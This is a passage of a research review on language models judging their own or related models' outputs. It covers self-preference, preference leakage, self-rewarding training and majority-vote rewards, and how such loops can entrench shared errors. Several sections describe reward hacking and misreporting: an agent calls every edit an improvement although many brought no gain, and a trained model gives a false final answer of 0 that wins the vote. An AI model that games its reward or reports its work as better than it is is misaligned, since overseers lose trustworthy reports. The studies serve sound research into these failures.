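A judge may also respond to what it is told about the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task that required no writing to separate this effect from writing style. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

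Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this difference reflected quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also scored its selections well. After the team adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, the eight judges that used enough of the scale to distinguish good selections from bad ones showed no overall self-preference.

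The team then told the judges that a selection was either their own or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale with the "own" label than with the "other" label. For six judges, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them, compared with no label. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

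The identity a model is given can affect even its simple word associations. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a false identity, assigned every positive word to its rival Gemini and every negative word to GPT in three of four replications.

If a judge gives a bonus to work labeled as its own, the bonus doesn't affect best-of-n selection when every candidate carries the same label. But it could let more errors through when a verifier has a fixed pass mark. A model can also tell that a draft is its own when it revises the draft in the conversation where it wrote it.

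In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026), four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to use only capital letters. For each of 85 drafts, a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the fault without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

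Models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). The test therefore showed no sign that models resisted correction of their own work. But the other models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged, so Guey and Bougault say that effects smaller than about 13 points remain possible. The test also gave models a ready-made correction for a fault that is easy to check, whereas a scorer in a training loop usually has to find the fault itself.

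### Verifier gain

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a verifier improves a system's answers, which self-preference scores do not show. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They used the verifier gain from the filtering model, which is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the accuracy of the solver (the generator). The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one. In trials with up to ten attempts per question, it predicted the actual improvement well.

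Suppose a solver gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The invented verifiers below are equally accurate, but one is far more useful.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 89 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Verifier accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90.8% | 98.8% |
| Verifier gain | 0.8 points | 8.8 points |

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Reasoning post-training widened the difference. After this training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking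 their own work, but became more useful for checking other families' answers.

The team also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity increased. Gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

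These results may have an explanation other than favouritism. Reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model may find little. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Checking along the way corrects the errors a model can detect and leaves those it cannot, which are also the kind left by Han's repeated checks.

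The solvers' abilities also complicate the comparison. When a strong model checks its own answers, there are few errors to remove, and they may be hard to spot. Solvers from other families will on average be weaker. The solver in the table could gain at most 10 points from any verifier, whereas one with 50% accuracy could gain up to 50. Comparing equally capable verifiers on the same solver's answers, as Awuni and colleagues did with judges, would better isolate the effect of family.

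Some of the pairs that Lu and colleagues counted as cross-family probably shared a base model. DeepSeek's reasoning models in the size range they tested are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as stating it. A verifier that shares the generator's knowledge gaps is therefore least likely to help with factual questions, unless it can consult an outside source.

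### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a generator with which it shares no weights if the generator learned from a related model's text. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the teacher, the model that wrote the training data:

- The judge and the teacher are the same model.
- One descends from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
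- Both belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, three teachers (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3) each answered the same prompts, and the team trained a separate student on each set of answers. The teachers judged the students in pairs on questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. For each pair, the team measured bias by comparing the verdicts of the two students' own teachers. Each teacher gave its own student a higher win rate than the other teacher did. Both teachers judged the same responses, so a difference in the students' quality cannot explain this gap.

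The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. A student that wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% judged by the other averages 50%, so its excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the mean of this excess over the two students. The score of 23.6% for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 thus corresponds to win rates of roughly 62% and 38%. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B as the student, the score was 27.9%.

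The effect also persisted after a second round of copying. Li and colleagues had the Mistral students write their own answers and trained new Mistral models on them. Although the original teachers had written none of this training data, the score was 19.3% when the new answers were to the same prompts and 22.3% when they were to different ones. Features that a judge favours can therefore pass through an intermediate model with little loss.

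The score depended heavily on the training method. It was 23.6% when the students copied the teachers' answers, 5.2% when they learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of responses (using DPO), and −2.7% when the team only put examples of the teachers' answers in the prompt. Mixing in human-written text or text from other models reduced the bias roughly in proportion, but the team found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

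The judges did little better than guessing when the team asked them to identify their students' responses. A small trained classifier could nevertheless tell which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. The judges probably responded to traces of style and format, since removing these had reduced the strongest biases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise focuses on changing response style and post-training data to reduce self-preference. The leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming, where several answers may be acceptable.

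In preference leakage, the teacher's habits pass to the student through the training data, and a related judge then gives the student higher scores. The main experiment used those scores only to rank the students. A developer who used them to choose the student's next training examples would close the feedback loop and reinforce whatever the judge had favoured, whether a way of formatting answers or a false belief.

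The DPO version comes closest to a complete loop, because the teacher's judgments trained the student and the teacher then judged the student's outputs. It ran for only one round, and Li and colleagues measured win rates, which cannot show whether any particular error became more common.

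## Training experiments in which a model judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers, grades them and learns from its own grades. This completes the feedback loop that preference leakage leaves open. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

### One round, step by step

The team first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two small sets of examples drawn from human data. One held 3,200 answers to instructions. The other held 1,630 evaluations, written by an earlier version of the model, of answers that people had already ranked. The team included only evaluations that agreed with the human ranking.

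Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the system averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, unless the two grades are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new version starts the next round.

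The scorer therefore changes along with the generator. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. In the table, GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3 | 35.5 |
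| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7 | 31.9 |

To calculate the win rate, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A third round raised the win rate to 23.0%, a gain about half as large as in each earlier round.

The later versions gave longer answers, and GPT-4 may have favored them for their length as well as their quality. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later versions by a wider margin. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for both the reward and the evaluation needs closer study, even when the models differ, and they leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their setup.

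Scores on the two tests with known answers fell slightly while the judged win rate doubled. The team attributes the drop to training prompts that had little to do with the skills these tests measure. A judge that overlooked factual errors in longer answers could have had the same effect, and the team did not track individual errors from round to round. However, the model became better at judging other people's answers without any new grading examples, so learning from its own grades does not necessarily make a model a worse grader.

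### Why the gains level off

Later work found the same slowdown. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also trains a model to judge its own judgments, reran the original method with a control on answer length. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and then 35.5% over four rounds. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so these gains did not come from longer answers.

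Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trace the slowdown to the preference pairs. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO changes the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)

As the model improves, its worst answers become more like its best ones. The gradients from the preferred and rejected answers then nearly cancel, so the model learns little from the pair. In Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

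A stall of this kind also limits how far the loop can amplify an error. If all the sampled answers to a question make the same false claim, no pair contrasts the claim with the truth, so training on those pairs does not directly reinforce or remove it.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast between preferred and rejected answers by taking rejected answers from the original model when they scored lower, and preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained model when they scored higher. Llama 3.1 8B then reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute. The current model still graded the answers, so the stronger signal would also reinforce any errors its grading favored. But the new method scored 2.7 points higher than the best self-rewarding version on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which suggests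 that it did not generally reinforce them.

The same study included a simpler loop, in which the model trained only on its own highest-rated answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% after two rounds, then fell to 6.6% after four. Yuan and colleagues had likewise found that adding only highly rated answers did not help, whereas preference pairs did. Neither result shows which errors the models learned.

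### Self-bias during refinement

Self-refinement changes a model's answer instead of its weights. The model writes an answer, lists the answer's faults and revises it, then keeps the revision if it scores it higher than the previous version. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten rounds of this with six models, on translation, mathematics and writing that had to include given concepts. They define self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true score, averaged over all outputs.

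The translation scores run from −25 to 0 (perfect). A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations by each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. Quality did not measurably improve in the human ratings, although the text scored higher for fluency on an automatic metric.

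GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as a statement about rats that "have developed diabetes". After two revisions, the mistake remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score for the translation had risen from −11 to a perfect 0.

The gap could widen even if the model did not favour its own work. Any scorer that makes random mistakes will overrate some revisions, and a rule that keeps only higher-scoring revisions will accumulate them. Choosing the best of several answers has the same effect. When Llama 2 7B chose the translation it scored highest out of 32, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.8 for a single translation. A self-rewarding loop would train on the chosen translations, but Xu and colleagues did not.

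A further test gives somewhat better evidence about how models score familiar text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations, but all three models scored their own paraphrases more generously, relative to quality, than the originals. This was mainly because paraphrasing had made the translations worse and the models did not detect the decline.

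GPT-4 could often fix its mistakes when shown where they were. When a scorer with access to a correct translation marked the location, type and severity of each error, all three models' translations improved steadily. For these languages, finding the errors was evidently harder than correcting them, contrary to the usual assumption that judging is easier than writing.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

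*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding succeeds under certain conditions. The reward is an answer's log-probability under the current model, which is simpler than a written grade. As with majority-vote rewards, the answers the model already tends to produce score highest. In the earlier model of a scorer that shares the generator's preferences, this amounts to setting the true reward to zero and c to 1, and rebuilding the scorer every round.

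The proof requires four conditions:

- The training method can represent the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty.
- In every round, the model gives its most probable answer to each prompt a probability of at least p, where p is above zero.
- In every round, the log-probability of that answer exceeds the runner-up's by at least a margin m, which is also above zero.
- The KL penalty weight β is no larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs per round.

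Let κ₀ be the starting model's average of 1 divided by the probability of its own top answer. A high κ₀ means that the model spreads its probability over many answers. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

(1 / (mδ√n)) · [1/√p + √κ₀ / (1 + √(np))^((T − 1)/2)]

The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A single round can fail if the model's initial uncertainty is very high, but repeated rounds overcome this. Fu and colleagues describe the effect as a safeguard against a flawed starting model.

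However, none of the conditions depends on which answer is correct, and success means only that the model becomes confident in its own most likely answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. Then p is 0.6 and m is log 1.5, or about 0.41, so the confidence and margin conditions hold. With β = 0.1, one round of training to the exact optimum would raise the wrong answer's share to about 99%. If the model had instead started with the right answer at 60%, it would become equally confident in that one. The conditions can therefore still hold when the generator and scorer share an error, and the theorem then predicts growing confidence in that error.

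The guarantee is also weak for long answers. If each of 100 tokens in the top answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and the bound is uninformative unless there are well over 38,000 preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 in their second round. The guarantee also requires confidence and a margin in every round, not only at the start, so it assumes part of the stability that one would want to prove. Finally, a model that writes out a verdict may reject an answer to which it gives a high probability, so practical self-rewarding could correct errors that the theoretical version would entrench.

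### A loop with a cheap verifier

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a loop meant to reduce the cost of answering questions. A small student model answers first, and a verifier either accepts the answer or passes the question to a stronger teacher. The student then trains on the teacher's answers. Accepted answers go straight to users, and in the experiments with real language models they were not used as training data.

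The main run used Qwen2.5-7B as the student and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the verifier, on GSM8K problems. The verifier did not have access to the correct answers. In every round, it marked about 3% of the delivered answers as wrong. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%, while without training it stayed near 13%. The team used only one random seed, so another run could differ, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

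Training on the teacher's answers to the hardest questions, which were written in a style unfamiliar to the student, eventually broke the student's answer format until every answer was wrong. The verifier's blind spot hid this damage but didn't cause it. The damage occurred with teachers from both OpenAI and the student's own Qwen family.

The verifier, GPT-4o mini, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, because more capable students make more convincing mistakes. This source of blind spots is separate from a shared base model, which the experiment did not test because the student and verifier came from different developers. An experiment that compares related and unrelated scorers must therefore control for the generator's ability as well as the scorer's.

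Rajput and colleagues simulated training only on answers that a verifier accepted, using a simple classifier that sorted inputs into ten classes. The verifier accepted every answer in a fixed blind region and was reliable elsewhere. The results below are averages over 20 seeds after eight rounds.

| Training data | Student's error rate | Delivered answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 33.4% |
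| Teacher's corrections | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| Teacher's corrections and accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| All inputs, with a perfect verifier | 24.8% | 0% |

Training on the accepted answers as well as the corrections left the student with more errors than training on the corrections alone, but fewer than it had at the start. The team had expected that such training could raise errors above the starting level. It may not have done so because the verifier accepted right and wrong answers in the blind region at the same rate. In the filtering model, this means t/f was 1, so wrong answers had no advantage.

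Learning outside the blind region also helped inside it. Let q be the student's initial error rate, b the share of its errors that the verifier accepts, and s the amount by which blind errors fall for each unit of visible error removed. Training on corrections then brings the delivered error down to

qb − s · q(1 − b)

With q = 0.438, b = 0.764 and the fitted value s = 0.83, this gives the 24.9% in the table. Without carry-over (s = 0), it would have stayed at 33.4%. Testing amplification in the simulation would require a verifier that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones.

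### Agents that report their own progress

An agent can also mistake a lack of progress for success even when no training is involved. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. The sign-ups came from simulated users, and the agent could not see how many there were. Between versions of the experiment, Park and Choi changed only how the system decided whether to keep an edit. Each version ran three times, with six edits per run, and the site started with an average of 33 sign-ups.

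| Basis for keeping an edit | Kept edits that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's reading of the edit | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 edits as improvements, so a system that relied on its report kept every one. In one run, three good edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise and an email field to the landing page, and sign-ups fell to 91.

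The stronger model kept some unhelpful edits and also rejected 38% of the edits that worked. It had access to the whole page but had no information about how the simulated users would react. On a second task, where success depended on five visible requirements, such as a form and a text of 40 to 80 words, the same judge kept no unhelpful edits. A less closely related judge would still have lacked the information needed for the first task.

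This was a small pilot with invented user behaviour, so the percentages will not carry over to real websites. Its ground truth was also imperfect, because the simulation counted removing an email verification step as an improvement. The judge's objection was that this would only add unverified sign-ups.

### The case for using one model

A model can judge its own answers usefully when part of its training signal comes from outside the model. In URPO, a single model both generated answers and scored them, and it outperformed a baseline that used a separate reward model. It did not rely only on its own judgment, because some of its training problems had checkable answers. The results are average scores, so they do not show whether errors common to both roles became rarer.

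Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that shared parameters can limit reward hacking. They trained one Qwen2.5-7B model to translate planning problems into a formal language, judge the translations and repair faulty ones. A conventional program, the solver, then tried to find a plan. The reward for a translation was 1 if the solver succeeded, plus 0.3 times the judge's score. The judge learned to predict the solver's result.

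The solver can succeed on a bad translation, such as one that leaves out a difficult goal. The theoretical argument bounds how much the generator can raise its reward beyond what greater correctness explains. For a small parameter change of fixed size, the bound on this expected gain grows with the square root of the number of parameters that the generator can change without affecting the judge or the repair role. A separate generator can change all of its parameters this way, while a generator with a shared backbone can change only its own small head. That head held about 1.67% of the parameters in this model, so its bound is about an eighth of that for a separate generator of the same size.

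The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- Parameter changes are small enough for a linear approximation to hold.
- The direction that increases unearned reward is random, with no preference for any part of the parameter space.
- Every change to the shared backbone affects the judge or the repair role.
- The only changes that count are those that leave both of these roles unaffected.

The last assumption leaves out the main danger of a shared blind spot. If a change to the backbone makes the generator produce an error and the judge approve it, the change affects the judge, so the theorem does not count it. Training the judge on the solver's results would discourage such a change only if the solver rejected the translation. Errors inherited from pretraining are also unlikely to point in random directions.

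The practical results were nevertheless good. The solver succeeded on 70.8% of the model's translations, compared with 39.8% when the solver's verdict was the only reward. Among the translations that the solver accepted, the share that misrepresented the original problem fell from 35.7% to 6.4% with the judge, but was 33.3% without it.

The judge apparently helped because it did not learn its task perfectly. It gave accepted but unfaithful translations an average score of 0.48, and faithful ones 0.76. A perfect predictor of the solver's result would have given both a score of 1, so it could not have told them apart. Zhang and colleagues also tried three separate 7-billion-parameter models on the hardest type of block-stacking problem. These solved none of the problems, while the shared model solved 71%. The separate models may never have learned the task, so their failure is weak evidence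 that sharing prevents reward hacking.

### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about how often their commercial models grade their own answers during training, or how they check such loops for shared errors. Some published methods are only partial feedback loops. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model's feedback trains a separate reward model, which then stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues note this when they compare it with their own method.

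Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a training loop in which the model compares its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria, and the results serve as a reward. Moonshot also keeps updating the model's judgment with results from tasks whose answers a program can check, which gives it a source of correction other than its own scores.

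## Training experiments that reward agreement or confidence

Training can also score a model's outputs without a written judgment, using how often its samples agree or how confident the model was when it generated them. The generator and scorer then share all their assumptions, because the score summarizes the generator's own probabilities.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the responses. The updated model writes the next set of responses, so a question's label can change during training.

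Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, close to the score of a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### One question, sixteen samples

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Nine responses give the same wrong answer and seven give the right one. The majority answer becomes the label, so the wrong responses earn a reward of 1 and the right ones earn 0, the reverse of what a correct answer key would have given. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward (0.56) and divides by its standard deviation (0.50), which gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.88 and each right one −1.13. The update therefore pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

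He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the weight of the KL penalty, training to the optimum changes p to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and the wrong answer starting at 9/16, its share rises from 56% to 78%, 90% and then 96% over three rounds. Real updates change the share by less than this, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its probability. As in the theory of self-rewarding, neither condition depends on which answer is correct.

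When the vote is this close, the majority answer may change from one sample to the next. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability 9/16 and the right one with probability 7/16, a fresh draw of 16 responses puts the right answer ahead 22% of the time and produces a tie 17% of the time. A few chance votes early in training could therefore push training toward the right answer instead. Larger samples make such reversals rarer, which helps when the more probable answer is right but hurts when it is wrong.

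### Why these rewards often help at first

Wrong answers are often scattered, so most of them correctly earn no reward even if the label chosen by vote is wrong. Suppose four of the 16 responses share a wrong answer, three are right and nine give nine other wrong answers. The nine correctly earn 0, so nine of the 16 rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer accounted for just 16.6% of responses. The label was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right.

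Reward accuracy makes this look better than it is. In the example, only the popular wrong answer earns a reward. The three right responses earn 0, as do the scattered wrong ones, so training on that question still favors the error. A generator's characteristic mistakes are also the least likely to be scattered.

The improvement must come largely from questions on which the vote is right, and from learning that transfers from one question to others. He et al. found evidence of such transfer when they trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that its initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of the wrong answers, yet its accuracy rose on two sets of competition problems outside the training data.

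Some of the gains that carry over probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Zuo and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. A model that does worse on easier problems is likely losing marks for reasons other than mathematical ability, such as rambling or failing to state a final answer in the expected form. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Agreement is a good signal for correcting these habits, because responses that never reach a final answer cannot win a vote.

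### How each reward fails

Confidence can replace agreement as the reward. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, tuning each separately on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform, measured by average KL divergence | Slow decline |
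| Token-level entropy | Next-token distributions with low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high probability of the whole response | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a response falls with every token added, so rewarding high probability favours short responses. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but encourages repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and adding more of it improves the average.

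Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest and did not collapse during the first pass through the data. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, but even their most stable settings for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

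Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall in a 7-billion-parameter model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps on the same problem collection. After the collapse, it produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller model trained on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. The response earned full reward because every other sample also ended in 0.

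This collapse differs from the nine wrong answers in the example. In that example, the model already tended to make the error, and training amplified a blind spot that the generator and scorer shared. The model that collapsed could calculate the mass of sucrose and had no prior tendency to answer 0. Training led it to an answer that the vote scores too highly, which is ordinary reward hacking.

Freezing the scorer also affects the two problems differently. Shafayat and colleagues took a single vote with the untrained model, stored the winning answers and trained against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the original method's. When the labels no longer change with the policy, a constant answer gets almost no reward. But freezing the vote doesn't correct wrong labels, so it doesn't help with the question with nine wrong answers.

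Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by the size of the majority without knowing the correct answers. Stopping training early worked too, and labelling 1% of the problems was enough to find a good stopping point.

The damage from a collapsed vote may be fairly narrow. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority votes did about as well on programming and general-knowledge tests after the collapse as before, apparently because they learned to insert a false final answer but kept most of their reasoning intact. Rewards for entropy and self-certainty affect other tasks more, since they concentrate the model's probability on a small set of tokens.

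### What predicts success

He et al. attribute success to a match between a model's initial confidence and its correctness. To test this on single questions, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred. The model tended to end with the right answer on problems where the highest-scoring response was usually right.

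He and colleagues also propose using the collapse to choose a base model. They measure the training step at which the share of majority-vote rewards that are correct falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to reach that point generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs. They say it requires no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true reward, so the published version seems to need them.

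### Why collapse needs many problems

He and colleagues found that a model trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while every run with 512 or more collapsed. The theory for one question cannot explain this, because it predicts that each question will settle on its own majority answer, independently of the others.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference as a race between what the model learns about each problem and what it learns about all of them at once. In his simplest model, N problems each have two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

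zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to problem i, v is a parameter shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a general preference for the answer 0. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, so each problem settles on its own answer more slowly as problems are added. The shared parameter receives the signal from every problem, so it does not slow down. With enough problems, a small accidental bias in v has time to grow until it overrides the individual preferences, and every problem ends up with the same answer.

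The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)])

The initial tilt has size δ and comes from sampling noise. F is the average push that a vote gives to a problem's current favourite answer, and a is that answer's starting log-odds. With three samples per vote and a favourite of probability p, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The push is zero when the two answers are tied, reaches its maximum F* when p is about 79%, and falls towards zero as the model becomes certain. A small shared tilt grows while p is below 79% and shrinks above it.

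Suppose each favourite starts at 62% and λ is 0.1. The logarithm in the denominator is then 0.51. In Ding's simulations, the effective value of the numerator was about 2.6, so the critical number is roughly 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.51), or 510 problems. The simulated transition occurred at 536 problems. Doubling λ would cut the critical number to about a quarter. If every favourite started above 79%, the simple model would not collapse, however many problems there were.

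In these simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of problems. Accuracy stayed near that level below the critical number. Above it, accuracy fell to chance (50%) while the reward approached its maximum. The model therefore accounts for the fall in accuracy but not for the early rise seen in language models.

Ding then tested the role of the shared parameter in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After brief training on correct answers, it trained on majority votes alone. An ordinary version collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

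In a second version, Ding ran the network on the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. The subtraction cancels anything that pushes all answers the same way. None of the 168 runs collapsed. When he added a strong shared push back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared push caused the collapse in this network.

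The formula was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured the sharing in each network before the vote-based training and used a simulation to forecast the outcome. The forecasts ranked the settings by risk fairly well, but they were right in only 71% of cases, compared with 73% for predicting collapse every time. The formula treats how strongly problems influence one another as fixed, but training changed this substantially in some networks. That does not explain every miss, because one ordinary network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though it had almost no predicted growth in the shared tilt and this influence changed little during its training.

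Blocking one shared direction may also expose another. When Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across problems, the network stopped giving the same answer to everything but settled on an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a language model, which has many more possible answers and shared directions. His account fits the threshold that He and colleagues observed between 128 and 512 problems, but nobody has yet measured λ in a pretrained language model to see whether it predicts that threshold.

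### Exploration cannot overturn a wrong majority

A common remedy for collapse is exploration, meaning any addition to the training objective that keeps the policy's probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that if the reward and the exploration term both treat all answers alike, training on a question preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. An answer that starts out less likely can keep some probability, but it can never become more likely than the one that started as the most likely.

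One form of exploration gives a bonus to rare answers, equal to a coefficient c times −ln(the answer's share of the group). If c is 0.4 and nine of the earlier 16 samples are wrong, each wrong response earns 1.23 in total and each right one 0.33, so training still favors the wrong answer. A right response earns more only when 15 of the 16 are wrong, in which case it earns 1.11 and each wrong one earns 1.03. The bonus therefore keeps the right answer from disappearing, but the right answer remains much rarer than the wrong one.

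This rescue works only if c is greater than 1/ln(G − 1), where G is the number of samples in the group. The threshold is 0.37 for 16 samples. The bonus has to be about two to three times as large if the developer adds it after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation.

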